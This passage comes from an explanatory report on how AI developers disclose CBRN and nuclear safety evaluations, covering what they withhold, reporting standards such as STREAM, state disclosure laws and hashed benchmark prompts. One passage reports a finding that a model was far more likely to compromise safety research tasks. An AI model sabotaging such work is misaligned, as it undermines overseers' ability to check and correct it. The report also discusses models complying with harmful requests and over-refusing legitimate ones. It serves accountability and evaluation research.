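| Users' privacy | Applies to real conversations | Does not apply to totals | Does not apply |
| Commercial interest | Applies if prompts were costly to write | Applies if a score is embarrassing | Applies to ways of getting the best out of a model |

A prompt about a classified fact can reveal that fact, and so can a rubric that gives the correct answer. A percentage reveals much less. Anthropic published its nuclear classifier's detection rate even though the public can't see the government's list of risk indicators behind it.

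Unclassified prompts can also be dangerous. A realistic harmful request may have to mention particular materials or methods, so a published set of several thousand could suggest some that readers hadn't considered.

Test questions on the public web may end up in a later model's training data. The model could then learn to refuse those exact prompts but remain just as likely to answer similar ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight AI companies, found that models quickly reached the top of publicly described biology benchmarks. This doesn't prove that the models had trained on the questions, since they were also getting better at biology. SecureBio, which tests models for several developers, gives them only summary scores so that they can't improve their models on specific tasks, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

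Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations like those behind OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, but not the overall result. Commercial interest is harder to judge from outside. For example, if a developer doesn't publish how it got the best performance from a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is keeping the details from attackers or protecting their commercial value.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out what its member companies think they should disclose. It covers only biology and does not discuss classified material or users' privacy. Developers would publish the research question, the general method, the main results, the study's limitations and an example question with hazardous details removed. They would share detailed methods and full descriptions of possible attacks only with trusted experts and government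 agencies. They would restrict access to private datasets and specific model weaknesses even further, although they could share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

How much a developer publishes can depend on the test results. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that if a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that conclusion. Both positions are sensible, but together they mean the public will see more detail about reassuring results than alarming ones.

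### What an outsider can check

Google reports that outside testers judged Gemini 3 Pro's potential for nuclear and radiological misuse to be "moderate". Google DeepMind says the testers of chemical and biological risks carried out a scenario-based red-teaming exercise, but it says only that the nuclear and radiological testers "ran a series of evaluations".

Readers can check where "moderate" falls on the testers' scale, but not how many questions the testers asked. Google says it chose outside groups for their expertise, but readers can't assess that expertise without the groups' names. By the Frontier Model Forum's standard for biology, Google could at least have said whether the nuclear test was a benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or a controlled trial.

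A precise score can be just as hard to interpret without the prompts. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers can't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning. One redacted example would have shown which.

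Refusal scores have the same problem, although outsiders can send their own prompts to a released model. Their results would not confirm or refute Anthropic's 99.53%, because they can't reproduce the difficulty of Anthropic's prompts or turn off the production safeguards that Anthropic leaves out of its own tests. Sending harmful nuclear requests may also break the terms of service.

When enough of a test is public, outsiders can sometimes correct a misleading impression. OpenAI reported that its o1 and o3 models both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested them on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden progress from o1 to o3. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's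 report.

Reed and colleagues made a similar correction for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had compared only with earlier Gemini models. They added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six tests, the experts had answered a harder version than the model. The comparison was possible only because the human scores had been published. Without a similar baseline for nuclear requests, a reader would have little to compare a nuclear score with.

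Redaction leaves a different kind of gap in a risk report, and its effect depends on how well the developer describes what it removed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give an invented example of how to do this well in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They black out the dangerous content of a test question and its answer, but state roughly how many words are missing and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. A reader can judge the level of detail, though not whether the hidden answer was correct. If a developer deleted the passage without describing it, the reader couldn't tell whether it had removed a national security risk or an embarrassing result.

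### Outside reviews

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has an indicator on dangerous capability evaluations that compares what eight companies disclosed about models they released in 2025. For each risk, it covers what the company tested, which methods it described and how the results related to its safety framework. It also covers whether the company ran its final tests on the released version.

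Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI named specific tests for biological and chemical risk. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for help with such weapons but gave no details of scope or method. The institute found no description of such tests from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

Only Google's entry mentions nuclear and radiological tests. The indicator has sections on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, automated AI research and scheming, but none on nuclear risk. A company could therefore provide everything the indicator covers without having run a nuclear test.

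STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, asks for more detail. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. These include whether a developer states the number of test questions, gives an example, reports how uncertain the scores are and says whether anyone compared an AI grader with human graders. A developer gets full, half or no credit for each. The standard grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of a poor test.

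Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so only 23 counted. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and the remaining seven were met by none.

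No report came close to fully meeting the standard. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. None of the companies gave an example question, fully described how it got the best performance from the model, or stated what results would have changed its conclusion.

The scores are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies and considered any objections. The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but many of its questions would suit a refusal test. For example, Anthropic's refusal results would get credit for naming the grader and giving margins of error, but not for comparing the grader with human experts.

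A more recent review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, summarises a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed how open the companies were, how well outsiders could verify the results and how fairly the cards presented them. They did not test the models.

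They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, which depended on internal tools, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. For a time, outsiders could not test either model, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide in response to a US export control order.

Simula also criticised how Anthropic presented bad news. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this in the card, but Simula's researchers thought it had placed the finding inconspicuously under a reassuring headline. They noted similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors' models and test questions that had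 leaked into training data. A developer can similarly disclose a weak result on nuclear refusals and still leave most readers with the impression given by the average.

### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws that require large developers to publish some safety information. California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign. Under all four sets of rules, some information goes only to officials or auditors.

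| Rules | Available to the public | Available only to officials or auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Safety incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, with an explanation of any redactions | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a summary and a redacted version of each audit | Unredacted documents, for the auditor |
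| EU code of practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Full model reports, for the EU's AI Office |

An analysis for the California Legislature describes the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*) as "very light-touch". According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. They may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the public can't obtain those reports under the state's public records law.

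The amended text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) requires similar summaries, which developers may put in a system card. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

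The law defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But the summaries cover only assessments developers carry out under their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework specifies no nuclear test need not publish a nuclear result. The law also doesn't require developers to publish refusal rates.

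The law also exempts information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers added little to what was already on the web, so a developer might argue that such answers are exempt. It is less clear how the exception applies when a model turns scattered public facts into an explanation a novice can follow. Amazon's model may have improved people's radiological plans in this way.

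The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first US law to require an independent audit of large developers every year, starting in 2028. The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor gets unredacted versions of published documents and must have no financial conflicts. The developer must then post a summary and a redacted audit report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law also exempts some of the information from freedom of information requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

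The EU code gives officials much more information than it gives the public. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the evaluation organisation METR based mainly on the code, shows how a developer might comply. In this example, the developer always assesses CBRN risk as one of four main risks, sends its model report to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary. It also gives independent evaluators access to versions of the model with few safeguards. European officials could see nuclear results that the public can't, provided the developer has tested nuclear risk separately from the rest of CBRN.

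### Publishing part of a test

In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues withhold the text of their 15 most harmful prompts but publish a hash of each one, which commits them to those prompts without printing them. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing even one letter produces a different one, but it isn't practical to recover a text from its hash without guessing the text.

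Anyone who later gets the prompts through an approved channel can calculate the hashes again and confirm that nobody has changed the wording. Weidener and colleagues also publish how each model responded and which selection criteria each prompt met. To qualify, a prompt had to:

- involve a high-risk organism or toxin
- aim explicitly at harm
- ask for practical steps
- have no defensive or medical purpose
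- be specific enough for reviewers to agree that a model should refuse

Outsiders still can't judge whether the prompts are realistic or whether the researchers labelled the answers correctly, because the answers are private too. Weidener and colleagues offer some evidence on the labels. They compared the simple program they used, which looks for refusal phrases, with their panel of AI judges on 150 responses from the main benchmark, and the two agreed 97.3% of the time. In all four disagreements, the program had missed a hedged refusal, so the program's errors would tend to make models look less safe than they are.

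Developers can also give the sensitive details to a trusted body that can vouch for them. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out dangerous information and still get credit if an independent party, such as a government AI institute, checks it and provides a public statement. The statement should specify which results the party checked and whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. For nuclear tests in the United States, the independent party would probably be the Department of Energy.

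SecureBio publishes its own assessment alongside the developer's where public disclosure is appropriate, and corrects its assessment if it finds a mistake. This gives readers an account that the developer did not write. When a developer discloses only to a government, the public has no such account and has to trust both the developer and the officials. Such disclosure also depends on the developer and the government staying on good terms, as Anthropic's dispute with the US government in 2026 showed.

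An Illinois auditor could discover that a developer had misreported its results or ignored its own framework. But if the framework contained no nuclear tests, the developer could pass the audit without having done any. The auditor must have expertise in AI safety, which may not be enough to judge whether a nuclear answer was dangerous.

In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues withheld the attack plans but published who could take part, how they grouped participants, what the graders scored and what counted as material uplift. Readers can't regrade the plans, but they can judge whether the design supports the conclusion, which they can't do for Google's "moderate" rating.

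### How much secrecy is justified?

One argument for more secrecy is that nobody can take back dangerous information once it is public. Private companies may not recognise which details are sensitive, because they lack the classified knowledge to compare them with. Publishing scores can also be risky. RefusalBench named three models that refused almost none of its openly harmful prompts, and a similar table for nuclear requests would show a malicious user which model to try first. The Frontier Model Forum warns researchers against drawing undue attention to vulnerable models, but it accepts naming a model that is already public, partly because outside experts can then help fix the problem.

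The case for less secrecy is that developers test their own products, often under commercial pressure to release them quickly. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They do not accuse AI developers of anything similar. They argue that governments and independent experts need enough evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough, and that open reporting lets researchers find mistakes and improve the tests.

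Most of the details missing from nuclear refusal results would give an attacker little help. A developer could publish the number of nuclear and radiological prompts, the margin of error and how often its grader agreed with experts without revealing anything about weapons. The under-refusal rate is more sensitive, since attackers could learn from a high rate that the model is weak, but the developer could fix the problem before publishing the figure. It could publish the over-refusal rate immediately, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how often a model refuses legitimate requests, such as those from reactor engineers.
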